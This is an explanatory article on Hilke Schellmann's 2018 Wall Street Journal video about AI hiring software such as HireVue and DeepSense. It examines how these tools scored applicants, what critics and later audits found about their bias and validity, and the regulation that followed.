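# Hilke Schellmann's early Wall Street Journal video reporting on AI in hiring

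## How did Schellmann come to report on AI in hiring?

"Artificial Intelligence: The Robots Are Now Hiring" is a 15-minute video about software that screens and scores job applicants. The Wall Street Journal released it on 20 September 2018, according to TheTVDB's episode entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It belongs to Moving Upstream, the newspaper's in-depth video series on new technology and social change. Correspondent Jason Bellini presented it on camera. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter and documentary maker who taught journalism at New York University (NYU), was a showrunner and reporter for the series. She went on to test hiring software for several years and published a book about it, *The Algorithm*, in 2024.

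### From documentaries to Moving Upstream

Before she reported on technology, Schellmann covered social-justice subjects, including sexual assault in Pakistan, student debt and restaurant grading, according to *Humans in the loop*, a profile on the AI company Writer's website. She directed, produced and shot the documentary *Outlawed in Pakistan*, which premiered at the Sundance festival in 2013. A longer version on the PBS programme Frontline won an Emmy, according to NYU Journalism's faculty profile *Hilke Schellmann*. Her 2016 film for VICE on HBO, about how easy federal loan money drives up the price of American higher education, was a Peabody finalist.

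She had also worked for the Journal before, as a multimedia reporter leading the New York section's video coverage, and had directed video journalism at Columbia University's journalism school. On 11 August 2017, NYU Journalism (2017) announced her appointment as an assistant professor.

Schellmann had two titles on Moving Upstream, showrunner and reporter. A showrunner runs the editorial side and production of a series, and a reporter finds the story, people and evidence for an episode. Neither job requires appearing on screen. Bellini was the public face of the hiring video, and its catalogue entry names only Bellini. The short article that accompanied the video, Bellini and Schellmann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ends with an email address for each of them. The team was larger than two. Hachette Book Group's *Hilke Schellmann*, her publisher's biography, credits her with leading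 seven people at the Journal who investigated how AI is changing lives. "Schellmann's video" is therefore shorthand, and a line that Bellini speaks in it is weak evidence of what Schellmann thought in 2018.

The series' episodes, as described on TheTVDB, covered subjects from North Korean missile photographs to opioid treatment and gene-edited cattle, and Bellini presented nearly all of them. Several episodes dealt with robots that might take over people's work in factories and the garment trade, but only one dealt with hiring.

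NYU's list of Schellmann's work has three more Journal pieces on AI from this period, and all three were videos with Bellini as correspondent:

- "Deepfake Videos Are Getting Real and That's a Problem" (15 October 2018) dealt with realistic computer-generated video. Bellini tried one technique himself and, as Nieman Lab's *How The Wall Street Journal is preparing its journalists to detect deepfakes* (2018) recounts, ended up dancing like Bruno Mars.
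- "Facial Recognition's Growing Adoption Spurs Privacy Concerns" (19 November 2018) was a Moving Upstream episode in which Bellini found that the technology does not always work as advertised, according to IAPP's *Why the adoption of facial recognition technology should spark concern*. The Journal's own summary, which ETF Trends reprinted, mentions a company that claimed to identify potential terrorists from their facial features alone.
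- The third piece (30 May 2019) covered police departments, New Orleans among them, that use AI to analyse surveillance footage. A mailing-list post, Quaglia's *Police Unlock AI's Potential to Monitor, Surveil and Solve Crimes* (2019), preserves the summary and a link to the Journal's video site.

The next Journal piece on hiring in NYU's list dates from January 2020.

### A Lyft ride and two conferences

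Schellmann traces her interest in hiring to late 2017. The accounts of how it began are her own recollections, mostly from interviews around the publication of her book in January 2024, about six years later.

Schellmann had been at a consumer-law conference in Washington, D.C., and took a Lyft to the station for her train back to New York. She said on *AI + Hiring*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, that she asked the driver how he was doing, and he told her he'd had a strange day because a robot had interviewed him for a job. He had applied to handle baggage at a local airport. The "robot" was a pre-recorded voice on the phone that asked him three questions, she explained on Pioneers of AI's *How AI is shaping the job market*. She made a note, asked if she could call him, and then forgot about the conversation for a few months.

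Writer's profile dates the ride to November 2017, and Schellmann called it her "first touch point" with AI in hiring in an email interview with Knight Science Journalism. The year 2017, sometimes associated with her work on the subject, is the year of this conversation. Her first published report on hiring was the September 2018 video, about ten months later.

It is unclear whether the driver encountered any AI. Writer's profile suggests that he spoke to a conversational AI system that pre-screens candidates. But a machine can play three recorded questions and store the answers without AI, and Schellmann's retelling of his story leaves out how anyone judged his answers.

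The second encounter came in February 2018, at a conference on AI and ethics. Schellmann said in the Pioneers of AI interview that it was the first FAccT conference, an academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and that it was held at NYU. One speaker had just left a senior post at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Schellmann recalled on Sowash's *The Algorithm*, a podcast episode that shares its title with her book, that the panel was "sparsely populated".

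The former official was losing sleep over software that scanned people's calendars and counted how long they were absent. If an employer treats absence as a sign of low productivity, the software will mark down the people who are absent most, who the official said are mothers and people with disabilities. This can happen even if nobody enters sex or disability into the program. Employment lawyers call it disparate impact when a criterion that looks neutral disadvantages one group much more than others. The warning was as much about measuring current employees as about choosing new ones, but it reminded Schellmann of the driver's story, and she began to look into both.

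That search took her to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body of psychologists who study, among other things, how to select employees. At one of her first SIOP panels, in 2018, somebody demonstrated how software could use a candidate's facial expressions, intonation and choice of words to calculate how successful they would be in the job. Quartz gives a slightly different account, in which the presenter was HireVue, a Utah company that sells video interviews to employers, and the event was her first "HR tech conference", in April 2018. The two accounts probably describe the same spring, and perhaps the same session.

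The accounts agree that she was impressed. In the conversation with Sowash, she remembered thinking, "Wow, this sounds like magic," and wondering whether someone had found a better way to hire. In Publishers Weekly's *Getting Hired in the AI Age* (2023), she added that she was impressed partly because she had hired people herself and knew that it was hard.

Schellmann's retellings match closely, but they all come from her, so their agreement confirms little. Her admission that a sales demonstration dazzled her is somewhat unflattering for an investigative reporter, which makes the account more credible, though it also makes her later disillusionment a better story. By her own chronology, she had heard the former official's warning before she saw the demonstration, so she already had at least one reason to be suspicious.

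Schellmann was turning to technology anyway, so the Lyft ride explains less than its place in these interviews suggests. The driver and the former official led her to hiring in particular. In December 2017, within weeks of the ride, she published an article headlined "The dangerous new technology that will make us question our basic idea of reality", and she has said she was investigating facial recognition for the Journal at about the time she took up hiring.

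When Sowash asked why she had chosen this subject, Schellmann said it was hard to tell, then gave two reasons. The first was that she had little competition. She had walked the floor of HR Tech, a large trade fair for personnel software, and seen many vendors but very few reporters. The second was that the stakes were high. Journalists paid attention to algorithms that help decide prison sentences, she argued, and a decision about a job also determines whether someone can feed a family.

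### What the software did, and why employers wanted it

The products she saw combined two things that are easy to confuse. The first is the one-way video interview, in which the applicant opens a link on a phone or computer, sees preset questions and records an answer to each, with no interviewer present. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Schellmann described this as closer to giving a video presentation than having a conversation. A one-way interview doesn't have to involve AI, since a recruiter can watch the recordings later. Many of the applicants she spoke to assumed that a recruiter did.

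The second is the AI-based assessment, in which software scores the recording. In 2018, HireVue's software used a candidate's words, tone of voice and facial movements. It measured whether the mouth moved or the brow furrowed, and used those measurements as inputs to a prediction about the job. This is called facial analysis, as distinct from facial recognition, which tries to identify a person. Other vendors used only text, as in personality profiling, which infers traits from a person's social media posts or résumé.

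Hiring algorithms usually scored candidates by comparing them with the employer's own staff. Bellini and Schellmann reported that HireVue's algorithm compared candidates with people already identified as high performers on the job. On Orrick's podcast, Schellmann described how this kind of comparison works for résumés. The employer picks perhaps 50 or 100 employees it considers successful. The software looks for features their résumés have in common, then rates each new résumé by how closely it matches them. For video, the comparison group is people who recorded the same interview and now hold the job.

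The method is appealing because it starts from people who have shown they can do the work, but it finds whatever those people share, relevant or not. Nick, the columnist of the job-search site Ask the Headhunter, quotes an example from Schellmann's book: if most of the high performers have brown hair, an unsupervised algorithm could come to choose only people with brown hair. This is more likely when the group is small, because among 50 people and hundreds of measured features, some will coincide by chance. It is also more likely when the employer supplies no data on its weaker staff, because the software cannot detect that they have brown hair too. If a company has mostly hired white men, the benchmark will tend to favor white men as well.

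Employers bought these tools mainly because they received so many applications. Job sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Monster let people apply for many positions quickly, and large companies felt swamped. In interviews from 2024 onwards, Schellmann cited about 3 million applications a year at Google, about 5 million résumés at IBM, and more than 220,000 applications for one summer internship programme at Goldman Sachs.

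She has said that no human staff could read so many applications, which is a slight exaggeration. At one minute each, Google's 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 25 recruiters. Interviewing all of those applicants for half an hour each would take about 750 people working full time for a year. The strain is worst when an employer must fill many positions at once. In a case from the book that Nick also cites, one company put 50,000 applicants through HireVue interviews in a weekend to staff 1,500 locations.

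This explains where employers used the software in the hiring process. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, the professional association for personnel managers, describes HireVue's product as most often an automated screen at the start of high-volume hiring. According to Schellmann, the technology spread first in retail and fast food, where staff turn over quickly, and was later used in hiring flight attendants and teachers. Vendors promised these employers speed, and also that the software would find the best-qualified candidates without bias.

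## What did the 2018 video show, and how did it present the technology?

In the video, Bellini visits HireVue in Utah, and its chief executive, Kevin Parker, makes the case for the company's software. The episode also covers DeepSense, a program that infers personality from social media. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a sociologist and law professor then at Cornell University, is the critic. *Fortune 500 corporations are using artificial intelligence to interview job candidates*, a post by the viewer cageymaru on a computer-hardware forum, summarises the episode and quotes part of the interview with Ajunwa.

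According to this summary, almost all Fortune 500 companies use some form of automation in hiring. That is weak evidence that they use AI, since a keyword search through résumés is also automation. The companion article reports that HireVue was supplying its AI-based assessments to over 50 companies. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study that the nonprofit Upturn published that December, cites industry analysts who put the figure at 250 of HireVue's 650 customers. The analysts may have counted every customer that used a predictive feature, while the Journal may have counted only those that used the full assessment. By either count, most of HireVue's customers used it only to record interviews.

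Unilever and Hilton are the clients that cageymaru names.

### How HireVue produced a score

The software transcribed each recorded answer and analyzed the choice and grouping of words (the companion article's "word clusters"). It also measured volume, intonation and speed, and compared video frames to detect very brief facial movements, or microexpressions. HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, put the total number of features at 25,000 in a September 2017 Business Insider video, *We tried the AI software companies like Goldman Sachs and Unilever use*. Only a very small share of them came from the face, according to an undated HireVue statement. Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that the company stopped using facial data in January 2021.

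HireVue then built a model that related these measurements to the employer's records of how well its staff performed. The model gave each new applicant an "insight score" from 0 to 100. Employers could automatically pass high scorers on to a recruiter and, as Rieke and Bogen point out, automatically reject everyone below a threshold.

The software needs to compare high performers with other staff, because a trait common in the first group may be just as common in the second. For example, a company might rate 50 of its 200 support staff as high performers, and 40 of those 50 might nod often while they talk. If 120 of the other 150 also nod often, the rate is 80 per cent in both groups. One in four nodders is then a high performer, the same proportion as among all staff, so nodding doesn't help the company judge an applicant. If only 45 of the other 150 nod often, 40 of the 85 nodders are high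 performers, nearly half, and nodding is informative, at least about the present staff.

According to cageymaru, the software compared applicants with a highly rated employee, but this description leaves out the other 150 people. Parker explained more carefully that the model captured all the expressions seen in top performers but used only those relevant to predicting what mattered. Finding out which are relevant requires data on weaker staff, and HireVue probably had some. *HireVue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias* (Larsen, 2018), a company blog post from three months before the video, gives the example of top technical-support staff who speak more slowly "than the rest".

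Even with the right comparison group, if none of the 25,000 features had anything to do with the job, about 1,250 would still pass the usual 5 per cent test for chance. A company can check for this by testing the finished model on employees whose data was not used to build it. HireVue wrote that its models used only scientifically validated factors and predicted performance more accurately than human evaluators, but neither its statement nor Larsen's post includes figures from such a test.

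The employer's ratings are another weak point, because a model trained on bad ratings learns to reproduce them. Rieke and Bogen cite a McKinsey finding that only 14 per cent of executives believe they can identify the high and low performers at their companies. They also describe a résumé-screening company whose model had picked out the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

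It isn't clear what the score measured. HireVue's statement describes it as the likelihood of success in a job, while Larsen told Business Insider that it was essentially a ranking against the other candidates. Rich Feloni, the reporter who tried the software, came second with a score of 65 per cent. If the score is a ranking, second place should be close to 100 unless there were very few candidates.

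### Parker's case against human interviewers

Parker argued that software removes human bias from hiring and gives applicants an equal chance. Larsen expanded on this argument in a post, writing that human interviewers ask applicants different questions, notice things irrelevant to the work and often rely on gut instinct, while a model applies the same standard to everyone. Larsen added that anyone who suspects a model of bias can test and change it, which is hard to do with a manager.

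HireVue's procedure was to check the performance data for bias, build the model and then test it for adverse (or disparate) impact. For example, if slow speech helped predict success but was more common in men and raised their scores above women's, the company could remove that feature, retrain the model and test it again.

This is a limited advantage over an unexamined human interview. Other features may carry the same information as the one HireVue switched off. Rieke and Bogen credit the company with some steps against bias. But they found no vendor that appeared to test for adverse impact by religion, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, and vendors almost always tested for bias internally, with no independent check on the results.

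A test for adverse impact also can't show that a model works. Under the four-fifths rule, a common standard, every group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of 18 assessment vendors, lists this standard for HireVue. If 36 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.83 and the model complies. A coin toss would pass about half of each group, giving a ratio close to 1, but it would be useless for choosing staff. Parker's claim about fairness and the claim that the scores predict job performance therefore need separate evidence.

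### DeepSense and the difference between legal and ethical

Unlike HireVue, whose applicants knew they were recording an interview, DeepSense could profile applicants without any contact with them. The companion article reported that hiring managers could use it with or without a candidate's knowledge. DeepSense needed only an email address, a LinkedIn link, a Twitter handle or a phone number to produce a profile, according to *Frrole DeepSense Dashboard*, David's launch notice on Product Hunt.

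Frrole, the Indian start-up that made DeepSense, began as an online social newspaper and later analysed Twitter data, according to FactorDaily's *Curmudgeon or Captain Cool*. DeepSense later became Humantic. The program's profiles used two established personality schemes. OCEAN, also known as the Big Five, covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. DISC sorts people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The program also inferred learning ability, teamwork and "stability potential" from LinkedIn, Twitter and blogs, according to Open's *Software Becomes Truly Intelligent When it Simulates Data*.

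Frrole's co-founder, Amarpreet Kalkat, believed that personality often determines who is a good candidate. Even if he is right, DeepSense has to correctly infer personality from posts and job performance from personality. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program's estimate of a trait has a correlation of 0.4 with the real trait, and the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. If the posts contain no other information about performance, the correlation between the estimate and performance is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and the estimate accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance between workers.

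Two writers tried the program on themselves. In 2018 it rated one of them "47% anxious" with low potential for stability, according to Privacy International's *DeepSense claims analysing Twitter feeds predicts employee viability*. The result seemed to describe his last few months on Twitter fairly, but not the whole person. Early in 2019 it told the other, in Screenshot's *What happens when an AI machine decides you are 'easy going'?*, that she could be friendly at times but was critical when the situation demanded it. Almost anyone would accept that description, so her agreement would prove little. When a Product Hunt user asked how the program judged people with hardly any social-media presence, Kalkat answered that such people were quite unlikely to exist.

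Bellini asked Ajunwa whether it was legal to assess applicants this way. She replied that it was "perfectly legal" because the information was public. When he asked whether it was ethical, she said that people who post on Twitter do not imagine that somebody will collect their posts to use against them, and that it was important to stop and ask, "Is this working for society?"

The distinction is sound, because making a remark public does not mean agreeing to every later use of it, and an applicant who doesn't know about the profile cannot correct it. But her first answer, at least as cageymaru copied it, was too simple, because reading public posts may be legal even when basing a hiring decision on them is not. Rieke and Bogen note that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which imposes accuracy requirements, often applies to background checks that draw on social media. Posts can also reveal pregnancy,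 disability or sexual identity, which employers should not consider. The platforms also had their own rules, and in November 2018, two months after the video, Facebook and Twitter cut off Predictim, a service that scored babysitters from their posts.

### One biased manager or one faulty algorithm

In the companion article, Ajunwa made a different argument, about scale: a faulty algorithm could do more damage than one biased human manager. She later gave her reasons in a blog post, Ajunwa, in *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*. Together with a remark she made on the radio, which Berkman Klein Center's *Your AI Interviewer Will See You Now* (2019) reproduces, they come to roughly this:

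1. People design hiring software, so automation does not by itself remove human bias.
2. One program can screen thousands of applicants, and one manager sees far fewer.
3. The program applies its rules to all of them, so any bias in it recurs on that scale.
4. Without audits the bias may stay hidden, especially if people assume that software is impartial.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument is. A manager who interviews 200 people a year and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them out of prejudice harms 20 people. A program that screens 100,000 people and wrongly rejects 2 per cent harms 2,000, a hundred times as many, even though it is only a fifth as biased as the manager.

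But interviewing all 100,000 people would take 500 managers, and if they were all as prejudiced as the first, they would wrongly reject 10,000 people. On these figures, the employer should use the program. Screening more people produces more errors with either method, and Ajunwa's argument can't show whether managers or software have the higher error rate.

Her third premise is harder to answer. Managers differ, so an applicant one manager dislikes may do well with the next. If five employers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and their errors are unrelated, all five will wrongly reject the same person in one case in 100,000. If all five use a program that can't handle the applicant's accent, all five may reject them. HireVue built a separate model for each type of job, which makes identical faults less likely, but faults in the underlying speech recognition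 can still carry over from one model to the next. Rieke and Bogen report that such software can perform poorly with regional and non-native accents.

Human prejudice isn't random either. Rieke and Bogen cite a meta-analysis of field experiments on hiring in the United States from 1989 to 2015. It found that white applicants received 36 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified African Americans, and that discrimination against African Americans had not declined over time. An applicant who meets prejudice at one company is likely to meet it at the next, so the five employers' errors are not really independent.

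Jason Dana, a behavioural scientist at Yale, said in a CNBC video about HireVue that unstructured interviews, where the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, are also not very good at picking people who will do the job well (transcript in Coconote's *AI Transforming Job Interviews for the Future*). Research cited by Rieke and Bogen found structured interviews considerably better at predicting performance. This supports HireVue less than it seems to, because an employer can ask everyone the same questions and have a recruiter watch the answers without AI.

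Ajunwa and Larsen agreed more than the video suggests by presenting them as opposing critic and vendor. She warned that bias multiplies without audits, and he defended the software partly because people could audit it. They disagreed about whether HireVue's checks on its own models were enough.

### The framing, and two other reports

The title, "The Robots Are Now Hiring", is inaccurate. Larsen was already complaining in June 2018 that his model was not a robot and that recruiters chose whom to hire. The episode's description is more accurate, giving Bellini and Schellmann's subject as AI that companies use "to weed out job applicants". Rieke and Bogen also concluded that employers seldom use such tools to decide to hire someone but often use them to automate rejections.

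The description then includes the question, "But is this practice fair?" This is a good question for a general audience, and it moved the subject beyond speed and convenience, but it also rests on the assumption that the software can tell good candidates from bad ones. In cageymaru's summary, Parker speaks for the product and Ajunwa responds on law, ethics and society. Nobody in it disputes that a face or a tone of voice predicts job performance, and neither the summary nor the companion article reports an independent test of HireVue or DeepSense. The summary describes the software as picking "the very best candidate for the job", so this viewer accepted the vendor's central claim as fact, though one forum post is only slight evidence of how viewers took the episode.

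CNBC's video, whose transcript is undated, is more favourable to HireVue. The reporter applied for an imaginary customer service job at a paper company and enjoyed the interview, though she missed being able to crack jokes. One speaker said that looking up before answering is a strong sign of creative thought, and CNBC did not challenge the claim. The video also included criticism from Dana, who warned that employers might keep hiring the same sort of person, and from the body-language expert Patti Wood, who worried about applicants who are good with people but uncomfortable in front of a camera. CNBC's trial, like Feloni's at Business Insider, showed what the interview was like but not whether the score was right, since neither reporter went on to do the job.

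The Journal had reported on the same technology in June 2017, in an article by Kelsey Gee that is still available from Fox Business as *In Unilever's radical hiring experiment, resumes are out, algorithms are in*. Gee gave much more detail about one employer, Unilever, which had received 275,400 applications for early-career posts and made more than 450 hires. Software discarded over half of the applications, 12 short online games cut the remainder to a third or less, and HireVue's video interview came next. Applicants met a person only in the final round. Gee quoted one warning that algorithms alone cannot remove bias, from Jeanette Maister, whose own firm sold AI recruiting services. The 2018 video went further by featuring an outside critic and raising the question of fairness directly.

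Gee's article covered results better. Unilever called the new process more accurate because 80 per cent of the applicants who reached the final round now got offers. That shows managers liked the finalists, but it doesn't show how good the finalists were at the work. Applicants in the United States and Canada now came from more than 2,600 colleges, three times as many as before, but Unilever had also started advertising on Facebook and careers sites, so the increase can't be credited to the algorithms alone. Its spokeswoman, Joelle Hutcheon, told Gee it was too early to say whether the new methods produced stronger employees. When the video came out 15 months later, the first of those hires could have been at work for well over a year, but cageymaru's summary includes nothing about how they had performed.

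## Did the vendors' claims hold up?

HireVue stopped scoring faces about 18 months after the Journal's video, and it found in its own research that scoring them had added very little. The video's other claim, that software can infer a useful personality profile from what people write online, also held up poorly. Schellmann and seven colleagues audited DeepSense's successor and found that the same person often got very different scores from a résumé and a LinkedIn page.

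### The end of facial analysis

*A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019), a Washington Post investigation, gave more detail on HireVue's scoring than the Journal had. By October 2019, more than 100 employers used the assessments, and the software had analysed over a million applicants. HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, said that "facial action units", the small movements the software measured, could make up 29 per cent of a person's score. Words and tone of voice made up the rest.

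Larsen told Harwell that employers had current staff, from high to low achievers, take the assessment, so HireVue did have data on weaker workers. But the results clients reported were mostly about speed and cost. Hilton said the interviews had cut its average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Unilever said they saved 100,000 hours of interviewing a year and reported about 16 per cent more "diversity hires". No client in the article gave figures on how well the new staff did their jobs. HireVue declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was exploring one.

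On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. EPIC (2019) accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices, including falsely denying that it used facial recognition. According to the complaint's text in the AI Incident Database, HireVue had said that it did not track facial features to identify people. That part of the dispute depends on whether "facial recognition" includes measuring expressions. EPIC's other charge, that applicants could not find out how a secret algorithm judged them, does not depend on that definition. The complaint was only an allegation, and the FTC did not have to act on it.

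HireVue's chief data scientist announced on 12 January 2021 that the company had removed visual analysis from its new assessment models (Zuloaga, 2021, *Industry leadership*). SHRM dates the removal to March 2020.

Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures measure how much worse the predictions would be if the model had only the applicant's words, not how good the predictions were to begin with. If a model's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, for example, losing 4 per cent of the variation it explained would lower the correlation to about 0.29. A model that predicted performance poorly could lose the same 4 per cent.

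Mondragon's 29 per cent and Zuloaga's 0.25 per cent can both be true. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do usually "align closely", so a model can give weight to both even though either would do almost as well alone. This is a problem for applicants whose faces don't match their words, perhaps because of a disability or a different culture. If two people give equally good answers but are 50 points apart on the facial part of the score, a weight of 29 per cent puts them 14.5 points apart overall, while the employer gains almost no accuracy.

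HireVue said it removed facial analysis because software had become much better at analysing language, so the face no longer added much, and because the public was worried. Parker said the extra value wasn't worth the concern it caused. HireVue did not concede that its earlier product had been unsound, and Zuloaga maintained that facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter.

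Neither Zuloaga's announcement nor the reports by Kahn and SHRM mention the Journal's video. Kahn attributes the decision partly to criticism and describes EPIC's complaint. The timing also fits the later pressure better, since HireVue dropped the feature within five months of Harwell's article. The video may have helped publicize the subject, but there is no evidence that it changed the product.

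### Why a face is weak evidence

The scientific objection comes from a 2019 review by the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who assessed more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and emotion. Barrett told Harwell that software has become good at detecting a movement, such as a frown, but is still poor at working out what it means. People scowl when they concentrate, feel confused or have gas, and Barrett has estimated that they scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry.

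Suppose an applicant is angry in 10 of 100 moments and scowls in 3 of those 10, but also scowls in 9 of the other 90. Only 3 of the 12 scowls then indicate anger, so software that treats every scowl as a sign of anger is wrong three times out of four. The error rate is probably higher in a job interview, because applicants concentrate hard and have little reason to be angry.

This is a serious problem for some of HireVue's claims. According to Mondragon, the software used the face to judge how excited someone seemed about a task, or how they would behave around angry customers. A model that related brow movements directly to sales figures, without interpreting them as emotions, could avoid the objection. HireVue would then need good evidence that the relationship held for new applicants, and its own figures suggest the relationship was weak.

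### What HireVue scores now

Removing facial analysis did not show that the rest of the score was valid. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) pointed out that HireVue at first continued to use tone of voice. That was hard to justify, because Zuloaga's 0.25 per cent covered all nonverbal data, presumably including voice. She told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors and under review. By March 2022, HireVue stated in a summary (2022) that its software no longer assessed any audio aspects of the interview.

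HireVue also paid for outside audits. The first, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, examined one ready-made assessment for early-career applicants and concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to ORCAA (2021), HireVue often had no data on applicants' disability, religion or national origin, so the firm's recommendations on those groups were more tentative. ORCAA also advised HireVue to look into possible bias against different accents. Minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the system had trouble scoring and passed to human reviewers.

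A second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, covered how HireVue's psychologists build their tests. HireVue (2021) published the audit's conclusion that the company met or exceeded industry standards. An audit is better evidence than a vendor's word, but a carefully built test can still predict poorly, and the published conclusions of the two audits include no figure for how well scores predicted job performance.

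The method has since changed more than the removal of the face suggests. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the answer into text.
2. A language model, tuned separately for each of 19 competencies such as adaptability or problem solving, converts the text into numbers.
3. A scoring model uses those numbers to predict the rating that a trained human would give the answer.

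In 2018, Hirevue's software modeled a good candidate on the employer's own high performers. It now uses the judgments of expert raters. This avoids some of the problems with small benchmark groups and bad performance reviews, but a high score no longer means that a candidate resembles the employer's best workers. Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the software and its raters, over 99,411 answers. That figure measures agreement with the raters, who may be wrong about who will do the job well.

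Research on human interviews suggests how well HireVue's raters are likely to predict job performance. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of studies, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42, and those from unstructured interviews at 0.19. If HireVue's raters reach 0.42, and the software has no information about performance beyond what it shares with them, its scores would correlate with performance at about 0.29 (0.42 multiplied by 0.69, the software's correlation with the raters). This rough estimate may be low, because combining several answers would probably raise the software's agreement with the raters, and a model trained on many raters may be more consistent than any one of them.

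On this estimate, the software would do better than a manager who asks whatever comes to mind and worse than trained people who ask everyone the same questions. In its statement, HireVue promises "greater accuracy" than traditional human-led interviews, which is plausible if "traditional" means unstructured. Much of that advantage comes from the structure, though, and the software mainly adds the capacity to apply it to thousands of applicants.

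Hirevue is also assessing how people sound again, in a newer product. In June 2026 it launched AI Interviewer, which interviews applicants by voice (Hirevue, 2026). Its English-proficiency test scores fluency and pronunciation, according to the readiness guide. These are reasonable things to measure in a language test if the job requires them.

### Personality scores that change with the source

DeepSense is now Humantic AI, as the company's website confirms. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested it and a competitor, Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. Schellmann was one of the eight authors, alongside data scientists, a sociologist and an industrial psychologist, and the study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021, after the video, so the program may have changed since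 Bellini and Schellmann reported on it.

The team tested whether the programs gave the same person the same result when nothing relevant had changed, not whether the programs' results described people correctly. Two conflicting results can't both be right, even if nobody knows the correct one. Consistent results can still be wrong, so passing this test would not have shown that either program was valid.

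The 94 participants were graduate students at NYU in data science, engineering and mathematics or computing. Résumés came from 89 of them and LinkedIn addresses from 92. The researchers ran different versions of the documents through both programs and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a standard minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

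| What changed | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé file format | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | as low as 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | 0.08 to 0.69 | not tested |

Humantic AI passed the file-format test, which compared PDF and Word files. Crystal failed the test, which in its case compared PDF and plain text. In two cases, a person's steadiness score was about 30 from plain text and 60 from a PDF with the same words. In two others, the plain text produced the higher score.

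The change of source mattered more. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.90, an applicant who ranks in the top half on one version has an 86 per cent chance of ranking in the top half on the other. At 0.09 the chance is 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that random scores would give. Humantic AI's figure is less certain than Crystal's because the two sources were scored four months apart for Humantic AI and on the same day for Crystal.

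Both programs let an employer rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if the source doesn't matter. This undercuts a defense a vendor could offer, that scores differ because a résumé and a LinkedIn page contain different information. Rhea and colleagues chose their tests because each one checks an assumption built into the product.

They also found why adding a link had such a large effect on Humantic AI. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, the program took information from LinkedIn and permanently connected that profile with any email address in the document. In one case it connected a participant's profile with the email address of a reference the participant had listed. The researchers could also change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The opt-out form appeared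 not to work.

Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined in order to stay independent, giving up possible access to the model and its data. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80 to 100 per cent and Crystal advertised 80 per cent, but neither published enough about its method for outsiders to check. The audit's sample was small and narrow. It did not test the "match" scores that employers might use to choose candidates, and it did not follow participants into jobs. Even so, scores this unstable can't be a sound basis for rejecting someone. Humantic AI now markets its profiles mainly to sales teams, to help them understand buyers.

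### New rules and a disputed case

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants. A program that judged an applicant's excitement from facial movements, as Mondragon described, would probably be illegal in the EU today. A program that scores only a transcript falls outside the ban, although the Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk.

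American rules deal more with discrimination and disclosure. Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain AI video interviews to applicants and get their consent. New York City's law, in effect since 2023, requires notice to candidates and audits of automated hiring tools, as HR Dive reports, though the audits check only for bias.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. It concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and applied for a promotion in 2024. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she asked for human captioning for her HireVue interview. Intuit told her the software had subtitles, but she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's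 automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

The ACLU argues that speech recognition software probably mistranscribed her answers before another program scored them. It cites a study in which several such systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. HireVue reports in its guide an average error rate below 10 per cent in English, but the rate for a small group could be much higher. The company also says that its scoring ignores accent because it uses only text, but an accent can still affect the score if it causes errors in that text.

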